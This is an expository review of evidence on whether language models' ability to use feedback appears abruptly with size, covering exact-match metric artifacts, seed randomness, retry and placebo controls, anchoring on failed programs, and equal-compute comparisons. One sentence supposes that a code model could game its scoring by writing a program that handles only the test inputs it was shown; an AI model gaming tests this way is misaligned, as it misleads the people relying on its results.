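*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* reports a correlation between first-attempt accuracy and normalized gain that has this weakness. The correlation averaged 0.50 across tasks, ranging from 0.24 on a mathematics benchmark to 0.97 on a programming one. Normalized gain was also based on each model's highest accuracy over up to 20 rounds, so it would count a lucky round as improvement.

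Models that depart from the usual pattern are more informative. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 answered questions slightly better than the 33-billion-parameter Vicuna (45.2% against 42.3%). It was much worse at judging answers (25.8 against 51.8) but slightly better at correcting them (45.4% against 42.6%). For this pair, skill at answering questions was a better guide to correction than skill at judging answers, as the base-capability view would predict.

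## The view that the threshold comes from the metric

The threshold could also come from the scoring. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a small model can get steadily better at revising and still score close to zero. When a larger model produces the first perfect answers, it seems to have gained a new ability. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about emergent abilities in general. Its experiments did not involve feedback, but they used the same four sizes of GPT-3, and the word-removal test uses the kind of scoring the paper criticizes.

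### How steady progress can look like a jump

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a model learns to predict the next token. Its loss measures how badly it does this: for each token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. In many model families, the average loss falls along a smooth curve as size increases. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a model with N parameters has a loss of

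loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. The probability of getting a single token right is then

p(N) = e^(−loss(N))

which rises smoothly toward 1. Suppose the correct answer is L tokens long and the test requires an exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probabilities multiply:

exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance, by contrast, falls roughly linearly as p rises. It is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the target, which is roughly L(1 − p).

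| Accuracy per token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 7.8% | 0.004% | 8 |
| 0.70 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.80 | 32.8% | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 77.4% | 35.8% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 95.1% | 81.8% | 0.2 |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.80 makes half as many errors in a 20-token answer, but its exact-match score rises by only about 1 percentage point. Halving the errors again adds about 11 points, and halving them once more adds about 24. The first improvement would barely show on a graph of exact match against model size.

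Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect even though the answer is a single token. A model gets full credit if it gives the correct option the highest probability and no credit otherwise, so a tiny change in probability can turn a failure into a success. The Brier score avoids this by measuring how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

Small test sets make the flat part of the curve look even flatter. On a test with 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%. A model with a true accuracy of 0.5% has a 61% chance of getting every question wrong, and would then appear to lack the ability.

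### Tests on arithmetic, published benchmarks and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, since earlier papers had presented arithmetic as a leading example of emergence. With exact-match scoring, performance jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement became gradual. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

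The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. The objection is weaker for text revision, where a sentence with one extra comma is nearly right. The survey also points out that the graph of the larger test uses a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look small. A logarithmic scale suits a test of a formula in which probabilities multiply, but a rise of that size still matters to anyone using the model.

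The researchers then examined BIG-Bench, reasoning that if the jumps came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities another researcher had compiled by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on some multiple-choice tasks, but these disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score instead.

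According to the survey, the count of 5 out of 39 depends on a strict cutoff, because only "emergence scores" above 100 counted. The score divides the range of a model family's results by the median step from one size to the next, so results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score 8.5. The word-removal results score 4.9 for GPT-3 and 11.7 for InstructGPT. But a family of four models can hardly reach 100 unless its median step is tiny, so these low scores are weak evidence against a jump. The hand-compiled list does not depend on the cutoff and supports the same conclusion as the count.

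Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in networks that process images. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only images with error below a fixed cutoff, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. In another set, accuracy at recognizing single handwritten digits rose smoothly, but a jump appeared when a network had to classify up to ten digits correctly to get any credit.

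These experiments show that scoring alone can produce a jump, but not that it produces every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Recalculating the word-removal scores

The formula can also be inverted to give a model's implied accuracy per token, which is A^(1/L) for an exact-match score of A and a target of L tokens. Scheurer and colleagues did not report the length of their targets. The one target they printed, "such a nice person and an idiot.", has about eight tokens and contains one remaining insult. Targets contain about four remaining insults on average, so 20 tokens is a reasonable estimate of their average length.

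Using a single average length is misleading, however, because a weak model is much more likely to get a short sentence right than a long one. A better calculation lets the length vary. Suppose a target sentence with no insults left has 5 tokens, each remaining insult adds 4, and the test has equal numbers of sentences for every combination of insults and removals. The targets then range from 5 to 41 tokens.

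| | Ada | Babbage | Curie | Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, exact match | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 38.5% |
| GPT-3, per token if all targets have 20 tokens | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| GPT-3, per token if lengths vary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| InstructGPT, exact match | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 35.6% |
| InstructGPT, per token if all targets have 20 tokens | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| InstructGPT, per token if lengths vary | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

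For InstructGPT, the apparent jump at 175 billion parameters disappears. With varying lengths, accuracy per token rises by about 3 points with each doubling of model size, across the whole range.

The GPT-3 results are less regular. Implied accuracy per token hardly changes between Ada and Babbage, rises by about 9 points per doubling between Babbage and Curie, and then rises by only 2 or 3. The flat start may be noise, since the scores of Ada and Babbage correspond to only about 14 and 15 correct sentences, but the rise to Curie is too large to be noise. So even if the scoring explains why the 175-billion-parameter model stood out, something may have changed quickly at a much smaller size.

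This calculation shows only that the scores are compatible with gradual improvement. Almost any set of rising exact-match scores can be converted into a more gradual rise in accuracy per token, so the calculation could not have refuted the metric explanation. There are also two reasons to doubt that the metric fully explains the threshold.

The small models must have failed on short sentences too. About 150 of the 1,350 targets contained no remaining insults and read roughly "such a nice person." Even if all of Ada's correct answers came from this group, it got no more than about a tenth of them right. A small chance of error at each token, accumulating over a long output, cannot explain a 90% failure rate on five tokens.

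Token errors are also not independent. Suppose a model copies perfectly but always ignores the feedback. Given the correct text up to each point, it will get the next token wrong only where it should skip an insult. With 20 tokens and one place to skip, it is right 95% of the time, which is the figure implied for Davinci, yet its exact-match score is zero. Accuracy per token could therefore rise smoothly because the models are getting better at copying, while the ability to act on the feedback appears suddenly. Ruling this out would require scoring the models separately at the places where the revision should differ from the draft.

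### Jumps that remain under graded scores

Several experiments have found abrupt changes that do not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their average training loss with their performance on 12 sets of questions. Performance improved steadily as loss fell on eight of the sets, but on the other four, which contained exam questions and school mathematics in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

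The researchers then rescored the exam questions with two graded measures, the probability given to the correct option and the Brier score, and the tipping point remained. Before it, the Brier score improved only toward 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. The models were spreading probability more evenly across the options without getting better at identifying the correct one. A graded score can therefore improve smoothly without any improvement on the task itself.

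However, Du and colleagues found that performance stayed flat and then climbed gradually, rather than jumping. They did not try graded scores on the mathematics problems, where a model must write out an answer, as it does when revising. Their threshold is also a level of loss, and models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. A small model could cross it by training for longer, so the finding does not imply that an ability requires a particular number of parameters.

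In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies. Small models remembered almost none of the biographical facts, while models above a certain size recalled more than 60%. This threshold also appeared in the loss, which is a graded measure.

Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model reduces its overall loss most by learning common patterns in web text, while a larger model can also store the biographies. When biographies made up a fifth of the training text, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times. The threshold moved to smaller models when the share of biographies increased.

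The same could be true of feedback. If training data contains few texts in which someone is criticized and then makes the correction, small models may not learn the pattern, and adding more examples should help them. The gains from training on feedback dialogues would fit this account. But it is still a conjecture, because Gu and colleagues studied recall of facts and a few simple reasoning tasks.

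### Jumps that depend on chance

More recent work suggests that the size at which an ability appears depends partly on chance. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. Researchers usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers, changing only the seed, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training.

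At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network per size could see a jump or a steady climb, depending on the random seeds. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a graded equivalent, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

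They found something similar in language models by resetting part of a trained model and continuing its training with 80 different seeds. At 0.5 billion parameters, only some versions could answer multiple-choice questions in the right format. At 1.5 billion, all performed at around chance or better. The failures at 0.5 billion came from the test's format as well as its content. Responding to a revision prompt also depends on handling the format, since the model must work out which text is the draft, which is the criticism and what it should write.

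Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the models. They studied five sizes of the Pythia family, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence, which requires copying from earlier in the text. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten seeds learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

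The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the new ability. The metric cannot explain this, because the probability itself jumped and a specific internal change caused the jump.

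Copying is part of the word-removal task, but this result probably doesn't explain the scores, because even the 160-million-parameter models learned the simple version, and Ada has about 350 million parameters. The role of chance is more relevant, because Scheurer and colleagues tested only one GPT-3 model per size. The InstructGPT models came from the same family, so they aren't an independent replication. With other seeds, the rise might have come earlier or later.

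### Smooth averages made of sudden changes

Other recent studies find smooth trends across whole benchmarks. *Universal scaling law* (2026) first adjusts accuracy for guessing and then converts it to

ln((accuracy − a)/(1 − accuracy))

where a is the score that a model can reach by guessing, such as 25% with four options. On this scale, results on several benchmarks follow a simple curve as training increases. Translated back into ordinary accuracy, the curve has an S shape, with a slow start, a steep middle and a slow finish. The trend is predictable, but someone who tested only a few sizes could still mistake its steep part for a threshold.

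The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a much broader analysis by Sun and Wang (2025), who examined 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. But combining so many model families could hide sharp transitions within them, because jumps at different sizes, such as 3 billion parameters in one family and 10 billion in another, would average out to a gradual rise.

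Averaging over questions also smooths the scaling curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems, which was based on models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. On some individual problems, however, larger models did worse than smaller ones. The average score on a benchmark can therefore rise smoothly even if models learn each part of it abruptly.

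Baherwani and colleagues saw jumps on single test items, while the studies that report smooth curves average over thousands of questions, which helps to reconcile the two sets of findings. Using feedback involves many operations, such as finding the sentence a comment refers to or keeping the rest of the text intact, so average performance could rise smoothly. Removing a named word is a single narrow operation and would be more likely to show a jump. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, which is a fair summary of the evidence on language models in general.

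### When only a complete answer is useful

Exact match is defensible even if the underlying improvement is gradual. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a contract that still names the wrong party is useless to the person who asked for the correction. For such tasks, the jump in exact match corresponds to a real jump in usefulness. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric depends on what people want, and say they know of no study of whether human judgment has thresholds.

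The choice of metric should depend on the purpose. Someone deciding which model to buy for unsupervised code repair needs to know how often the whole repair works, while a researcher asking why small models fail needs to know how close they come to a correct repair.

Partial success is more valuable when a model can receive feedback than when it has only one attempt. If a revision addresses two of three criticisms, the user can repeat the third, and the model may address it in the next round. A model that makes partial progress each time could therefore do well over several rounds despite scoring near zero on exact match after the first. A model that ignores feedback would not improve, but exact match after one round would give both models the same score.

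### Graded measures of feedback use

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before calling an ability emergent, including replacing exact match with a graded score and grouping test items by difficulty. Items in the word-removal test could easily be grouped by the number of insults in each sentence. If scores rose at smaller model sizes for sentences with one insult than for sentences with ten, that would support the metric explanation. If small models failed equally often on both, the length of the answer could not explain the threshold.

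The most direct graded measure for longer texts is the share of the critique's points that the revision addresses. Scheurer and colleagues used a coarse version of this measure for their summaries, but only with the largest model.

In Lee and colleagues' *RefineBench*, an answer had to meet every item on a checklist. Their results give an idea of how much such a measure could change a comparison between model sizes. If each checklist had exactly ten items and a model's failures on them were independent, the share of items met would be the tenth root of the reported score.

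| Llama 3.1 model | All items met, first attempt | All items met, after feedback | Implied share of items met, first attempt | Implied share of items met, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1.4% | 30.1% | 65% | 89% |
| 70 billion parameters | 4.7% | 69.7% | 74% | 96% |

The larger model gained 65 points on the all-or-nothing score and the smaller one gained 29, but both gained about 23 points in the share of items met. The larger model still corrected a larger share of the items it had missed, an implied 87% compared with 67% for the smaller one. The assumption of independence is rough because one misunderstanding can cause several failures, but most of the difference in raw gain could come from the scoring.

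Counting the points addressed can miss damage that a model does to the rest of the text. Edit distance to the target covers both, but only when compared with the original draft's distance. In the printed word-removal example, a model that copies the draft unchanged leaves three surplus words, so its distance is three. A model that deletes those three but gets one other word wrong has a distance of one. Both fail on exact match, but the second has removed two thirds of the draft's distance and the first has removed none. This measure works for narrow edits with a single correct result, but it would work poorly for summaries, which can be right in many different wordings.

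The third option does not require the model to write anything. One gives it the correct revision and calculates how much more probable the critique makes it:

gain = log P(correct revision | draft and critique) − log P(correct revision | draft)

Suppose the critique raises the probability of the correct revision from one in a trillion to one in a million for a small model, and from one in a million to 30% for a large one. With sampling, the small model will almost never produce the correct revision, while the large one will do so 30% of the time. But the critique raises the natural log of the probability by 13.8 for the small model and 12.6 for the large one, so it influenced both by a similar amount.

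A feedback message that repeats words from the correct revision could make that revision more probable even if the model hasn't understood the criticism, so it is necessary to compare the gain in probability with the gain from a placebo message containing the same words. One should also report the gain separately for the tokens that have to change. Even a large gain has no practical value if the correct revision still has a probability of one in a million.

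No one seems to have plotted any of these measures against model size while keeping the drafts and critiques the same. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas et al., 2024) is the closest study on revision. It tested how well four CodeGen models, with 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters, repaired 100 pieces of faulty code without critiques. It used exact match and two graded measures of similarity to the correct code, and found no evidence of emergence.

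Their exact-match result means little, though. In their worked example, the three smaller models repaired nothing and the largest repaired 1%. The method reports emergence only if scores deviate from a straight line by more than 10 percentage points on average, which cannot happen when all the scores lie between 0% and 1%. The graded scores are more informative, although they also give credit for code the model copied.

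*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) comes closer to plotting the use of help against size. It reports the accuracy of models of different sizes at eleven levels of hints and fits all the results for each model family with one formula. In its simplest form, this is

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the scale of the model, H is the level of the hint, the β values are constants and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability along an S-shaped curve. The full version adds a floor, so that accuracy can stay flat until a certain point before it begins to rise.

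In the simple form, a hint adds the same amount inside the brackets at every model size, but its effect on accuracy can vary greatly. A hint that adds 2 would raise one model from 0.2% to 1.8% and a stronger one from 12% to 50%. The weaker model would seem unable to use the hint, even though the hint is equally helpful to both models under the formula. The formula has no term for larger models making better use of hints, and the full version still fits the data well. If critiques worked in the same way, a threshold in raw gain would not require a separate ability to use them. The result may not carry over to critiques, however, because a critique refers to an answer that the model has to change, while a hint gives help with a problem.

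### What a smooth curve leaves open

The metric argument concerns only how sharply performance changes with model size. Neither a gradual rise nor a jump shows whether the ability to use feedback is separate from base capability. For example, Baherwani and colleagues studied a repetition task that involves no feedback, and the models' success at it still appeared abruptly.

All-or-nothing scoring can distort a test of whether the ability to use feedback is separate from base capability, because it can make unequal models look equal. Suppose two models must write a 20-token answer, with per-token accuracies of 0.60 and 0.80. Their first-attempt scores are about 0% and 1%, so a researcher might treat them as equally capable. If a critique raises both per-token accuracies by 0.15, the weaker model scores 0.3% and the stronger one 36%. The stronger model then appears to have a special ability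 to use feedback, although the critique helped both equally and the stronger model was already better at the task. A comparison of models with matching first-attempt scores is therefore convincing only if those scores are well above zero or the models also match on a graded measure.

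## Does feedback add anything beyond another attempt?

A better metric measures how much a revision has improved but doesn't explain why. Capable models also succeed more often when they try again without feedback. Unless an experiment includes such retries as a control, those successes look like gains from feedback.

### How retries can imitate a threshold

Suppose a model solves any problem with probability p on each attempt and makes up to ten independent attempts. It fails all ten with probability (1 − p)^10, so the share of problems it solves is

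1 − (1 − p)^10

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt (p) | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Solved within ten attempts | 18% | 65% | 97% |
| Raw gain | 16 points | 55 points | 67 points |
| Normalized gain | 17% | 61% | 96% |

None of these invented models received feedback. But if a critique had come before each retry, the same figures would make it look as if the small model could barely use critiques and the ability appeared at medium size. Dividing by headroom does not remove this illusion, because normalized gain here equals 1 − (1 − p)^9, which still depends on p.

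The calculation assumes that all problems are equally hard for a given model, which produces the largest possible gain from retries at any first-attempt accuracy. Real tests mix easy problems with nearly impossible ones, so retries help less. In the extreme case, a model always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the others, so its first-attempt accuracy is 30% and retries add nothing. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of retrying because they cannot calculate it from first-attempt accuracy alone.

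### Four kinds of retry

*Try Again, Don't Look Back*, a study that Yuvraj Verma published in July 2026, makes this measurement for code repair. Verma tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of code-writing models, on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks. Each model first wrote one program per task by greedy decoding. If the program failed its tests, the model had up to eight retries, this time with some randomness, because greedy decoding would have produced the same program every time. There were four conditions:

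- **Resampling.** The model saw only the original task, as in a retry control.
- **Placebo.** The model saw its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect.
- **Test output.** The model saw its failed program, the input that broke it, the expected result and the actual result.
- **Reflection.** The model saw the same test output and had to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program.

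| Model size | First attempt | Resampling | Placebo | Test output | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Resampling helps far less than it would if all tasks were equally hard. Eight retries raised the smallest model from 56.6% to 74.9%, but would have raised it to almost 100% if every task had been equally hard for it.

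The smallest model gained 12.2 points over its first attempt with test output and 18.3 points with resampling, so the feedback-specific gain was −6.1 points. Resampling was also the best condition at 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, reflection was 0.8 points ahead, but that difference is well within chance, and reflection used 2.5 times as many tokens.

Both conditions showed the model its failed program, so comparing them isolates the effect of the information in the test output. Models scored 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points higher with test output than with the placebo at the three sizes, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Verma repeated the experiment with two models from another family, DeepSeek-Coder, and with the smallest Qwen model using uncompressed weights. Again, test output was not significantly better than the placebo.

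These results do not rule out a small benefit. The difference was zero in one configuration and positive in the other five, and it averaged 1.5 points across all six. That is about six tasks out of 378, too few for any single comparison to detect reliably.

### Anchoring on a failed program

The two smaller Qwen models scored significantly lower with the placebo than with resampling, by 6.1 and 6.9 points. Verma attributes this to anchoring, a tendency to stay close to an answer already in view. When Verma compared the text of consecutive attempts, models that had seen a failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Cheng and colleagues found the same kind of copying when models saw wrong solutions to the Game of 24.

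An alternative explanation is that any extra text distracts a small model. Verma tested this by adding two solved examples from other tasks to the first-attempt prompt, which did not significantly change accuracy. However, those examples were correct programs, so the test does not show how a failed program from another task would affect accuracy.

With reflection, models were less anchored to the failed program. They produced nearly identical rewrites about a third less often than with test output alone, and at the two larger sizes, reflection did best of the three conditions that showed the failed program.

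The feedback-specific gain from test output rose from −6.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters to −4.3 at 3 billion and −1.0 at 7 billion. Verma's explanation is that the larger models anchored about as strongly as the smaller ones, but their failed programs were better starting points, so anchoring did them less harm. If so, base capability explains why models appear to begin coping with feedback at around 7 billion parameters.

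The six configurations support this reading to some extent. Models with higher first-attempt accuracy lost less from seeing the failed program, with a correlation of 0.96. In the table, the loss is the score under resampling minus the score with the placebo. The last column divides this loss by the share of problems that the model failed at first, a calculation that Verma did not make.

| Model | First-attempt accuracy | Cost of seeing the failed program | Cost as a share of problems failed at first |
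|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 points | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 points | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 points | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 points | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 points | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 points | 6% |

Verma points to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which had similar first-attempt accuracy and lost similar amounts despite their different families and sizes. The smaller DeepSeek model lost three times as much as the 6.7-billion-parameter one.

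But the correlation overstates the role of base capability. A model that fails more problems at first retries more of them, so it will lose more points even if anchoring does the same damage on each problem. When the loss is divided by the share of problems failed at first, it is about the same for every model up to 3 billion parameters, including the smaller DeepSeek model, whose first-attempt accuracy was by far the lowest. Only the two models near 7 billion parameters lost clearly less, and the correlation with first-attempt accuracy falls to about 0.6. These adjusted figures are rough (the largest Qwen model's loss amounts to seven tasks), and they leave open whether the damage from anchoring depends more on base capability or on size.

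Verma's conclusion about feedback does not depend on this. Test output did not clearly beat the placebo at any model size, so the experiment gives no sign that the 7-billion-parameter model had acquired the ability to use that output.

### Problems that models had failed eight times

Resampling solved about 40% of the problems that Verma's Qwen models had failed at first, so feedback had a high baseline to beat. Feedback might compare better with resampling on problems that a model rarely solves by luck. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested this with three code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. It included only problems that a model had already failed eight times, which left 290 problem-model pairs.

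Each condition allowed four more attempts. A program counted as correct only if it also passed hidden tests that never appeared in the feedback. When the model received test results, it saw up to six failed tests with their inputs and outputs. The placebo replaced these tests with the same number of general statements about what a program should do.

| What the model saw besides the task | Problems solved, out of 290 |
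|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and placebo statements | 11 |
| Its failed program and test results | 26 |
| Test results only | 15 |

The content of the feedback did matter here. When the models were shown their failed program, they solved 22 problems with test results that they did not solve with the placebo, and 7 with the placebo that they did not solve with test results (p = 0.004). Yet they did no better with the failed program and test results than with no information at all. Seeing the failed program seems to have hurt performance about as much as the test results improved it.

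İşcan also tested whether the harm came from the instruction to write a corrected and different solution, which accompanied the failed program. With the instruction but no program, the models solved 23 problems, close to the 26 they solved under blind resampling. The likely cause was therefore the program itself or the length it added to the prompt.

Given test results alone, the model solved only 15 problems, 11 fewer than with blind resampling. Anchoring on a program cannot explain this, since the model saw no program in that condition. The gap could be chance, but it may also mean that extra text of any kind distracts models this small.

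The model solved mostly different problems with blind resampling than when it saw both the program and the test results, with only 6 in common. This small overlap doesn't show that feedback lets the model solve problems that resampling can't, because two runs of blind resampling could overlap just as little when a model solves only 9% of problems.

The advantage of test results over the placebo is also less secure than the main result suggests. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the placebo solved 3 problems that test results did not, while test results solved 1 that the placebo did not. Those numbers are too small to mean much. A later test casts more doubt on the claim. It used 69 cases in which the model's best earlier program had passed at least a third of the visible tests. Feedback had looked most useful on such near misses in the main experiment, but this time test results beat the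 placebo by only one problem.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The choice of problems could account for most of the difference between Verma's results and İşcan's. Verma's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still had about 95 unsolved tasks after eight blind retries. In İşcan's main sample, test results raised the share of such stubborn problems solved by 5 percentage points over the placebo. At the same rate, the Qwen model would solve about five more tasks, or 1.3 percentage points of the full set, a gain that Verma's experiment could easily have missed.

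The placebos also differ. İşcan compared one list with another of the same length, while Verma compared test output with a brief notice. İşcan's placebo is closer in form to the feedback, but this probably made little difference, since adding the general statements to a failed program raised the number of solutions only from 8 to 11.

A third difference is that Verma scored programs on the same tests that supplied the feedback. A model could have exploited this by writing a program that handled only the inputs it had seen. That would have raised the score for test output, so this difference cannot explain why test output did badly.

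In these experiments, test output did not beat resampling. Comparing feedback with blind resampling shows whether giving the feedback is worthwhile, while comparing it with a placebo that includes the same draft shows whether the model uses the information. İşcan's models did use it in the main sample, although they would have done just as well without the draft and the feedback. A scaling analysis of this ability needs the placebo comparison, because the comparison with resampling also counts the harm from the draft. If that harm shrinks as models grow, feedback-specific gain will rise even if larger models use the information no better.

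### Comparisons at equal cost

Both experiments gave every condition the same maximum number of attempts, but written critiques take up tokens that a model could have used for further attempts. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared each method's accuracy with a baseline's at the same number of generated tokens, including those in critiques. The baseline sampled several answers and chose the most common one. The comparison used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks.

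No method was reliably better than the baseline in any of 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. In all ten, the method required the model to inspect its own work. The table shows the difference from the baseline, in percentage points, for the three such methods. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes and rewrites its answer three times. In Reflexion, the model reflects on its answer and tries again, and Mirzaei changed the method so that it always ran for three rounds. In the third method, the model picks the best of eight answers.

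| Model size and benchmark | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Picking the best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7 |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0 | −8.1 |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | −4.7 | −5.3 | −4.9 |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1 |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | −3.6 | −5.5 | −2.6 |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −10.1 | −2.4 |

At 7 billion parameters, picking an answer was no longer significantly worse than the baseline, but both kinds of rewriting still were. So over this range of sizes, the models became better at choosing between answers but not clearly better at improving them.

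In five of the six settings, Self-Refine was exactly as accurate as a single unrevised answer but used about five to six times as many tokens. It lost to the baseline mainly because using the same number of tokens to generate fresh answers and take a vote would have raised accuracy. Forced Reflexion scored up to 4 points below a single answer in five settings and matched it in the sixth.

The original version of Reflexion can also produce a false threshold, because it revises an answer only if the model judges that answer to be wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter model judged all its answers correct and never revised, while the 3-billion-parameter model often revised. A graph of revisions against model size would suggest that an ability appears between the two sizes, although the smaller model never tried to revise.

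Mirzaei's models critiqued their own answers without being told whether those answers were right. The results therefore show that self-criticism is a poor use of tokens for models of this size, but the experiments did not test how well the same models would use a good critique.

*Refining Over Resampling* seems to contradict these results, but it did not compare methods at equal computation. A model wrote eight solutions and critiqued and corrected each one over four rounds, then a vote over the revised solutions decided the answer. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method reached 58.0% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 29.4% for a vote over eight unrevised solutions. Each round required three texts per solution, so the method generated 104 texts, while the simple vote needed eight. The researchers acknowledge that they matched only the number of initial solutions.

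They also had the model correct its reasoning without critiques, a setup similar to the direct refinement that Saunders and colleagues tested. Accuracy was 55.6%, so about nine tenths of the gain over the simple vote did not need critiques. Critiques mattered more on AMC, a set of competition problems, where they accounted for 5 of the 15 points gained.

### Larger models and better feedback

Most of these experiments used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. Studies of larger models less often control for retrying, although the thirteen-model study by Cupiał and colleagues does.

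*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* tested some of the strongest models of late 2025 on 50 sliding-tile puzzles. A model that failed had up to three more attempts under each of three conditions. The first, "Repeat", presented the last valid board position as if it were a new puzzle. The second also described the error, and the third added the number of moves in the shortest solution.

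Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini both reached their highest result, 18%, with Repeat alone. Gemini matched it with the fullest feedback, but only under a different prompt. When the prompt contained step-by-step examples, GPT-5-mini did steadily worse as the feedback became more informative. GPT-5-Thinking, the strongest model, did better with more feedback under two of the three prompts and worse under the third. So even a frontier model can gain as much from another attempt as from feedback, though 18% is only nine puzzles.

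Repeat lets the model keep its progress, unlike a blind retry. It also hides the failed attempt, which prevents the model from anchoring on it. Because the researchers returned the board to its position before an illegal move, a message identifying that move added little. Repeat could therefore easily match the feedback in this experiment.

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) argued for equal budgets three years before these small-model studies, and they tested larger models. They compared writing and repairing programs with writing only fresh ones, counting each repair as one program. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, GPT-4's success rate when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once was 1.05 times its rate with 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and made ten repairs to each, its success rate was 0.97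 times its rate with 22 fresh programs. Varied first attempts helped more than many repairs to the same program, as one would expect if a bad first attempt holds a model back.

They also found that models that are better at writing fresh programs tend to be better at repair. On APPS, 1.1% of repairs by Code Llama 13B passed the tests, compared with 4.7% for GPT-3.5 and 10.8% for GPT-4. Without the comparison with fresh programs, these rates could look like a growing ability to use feedback. However, each model also explained its own errors, so the better models may have received better explanations.

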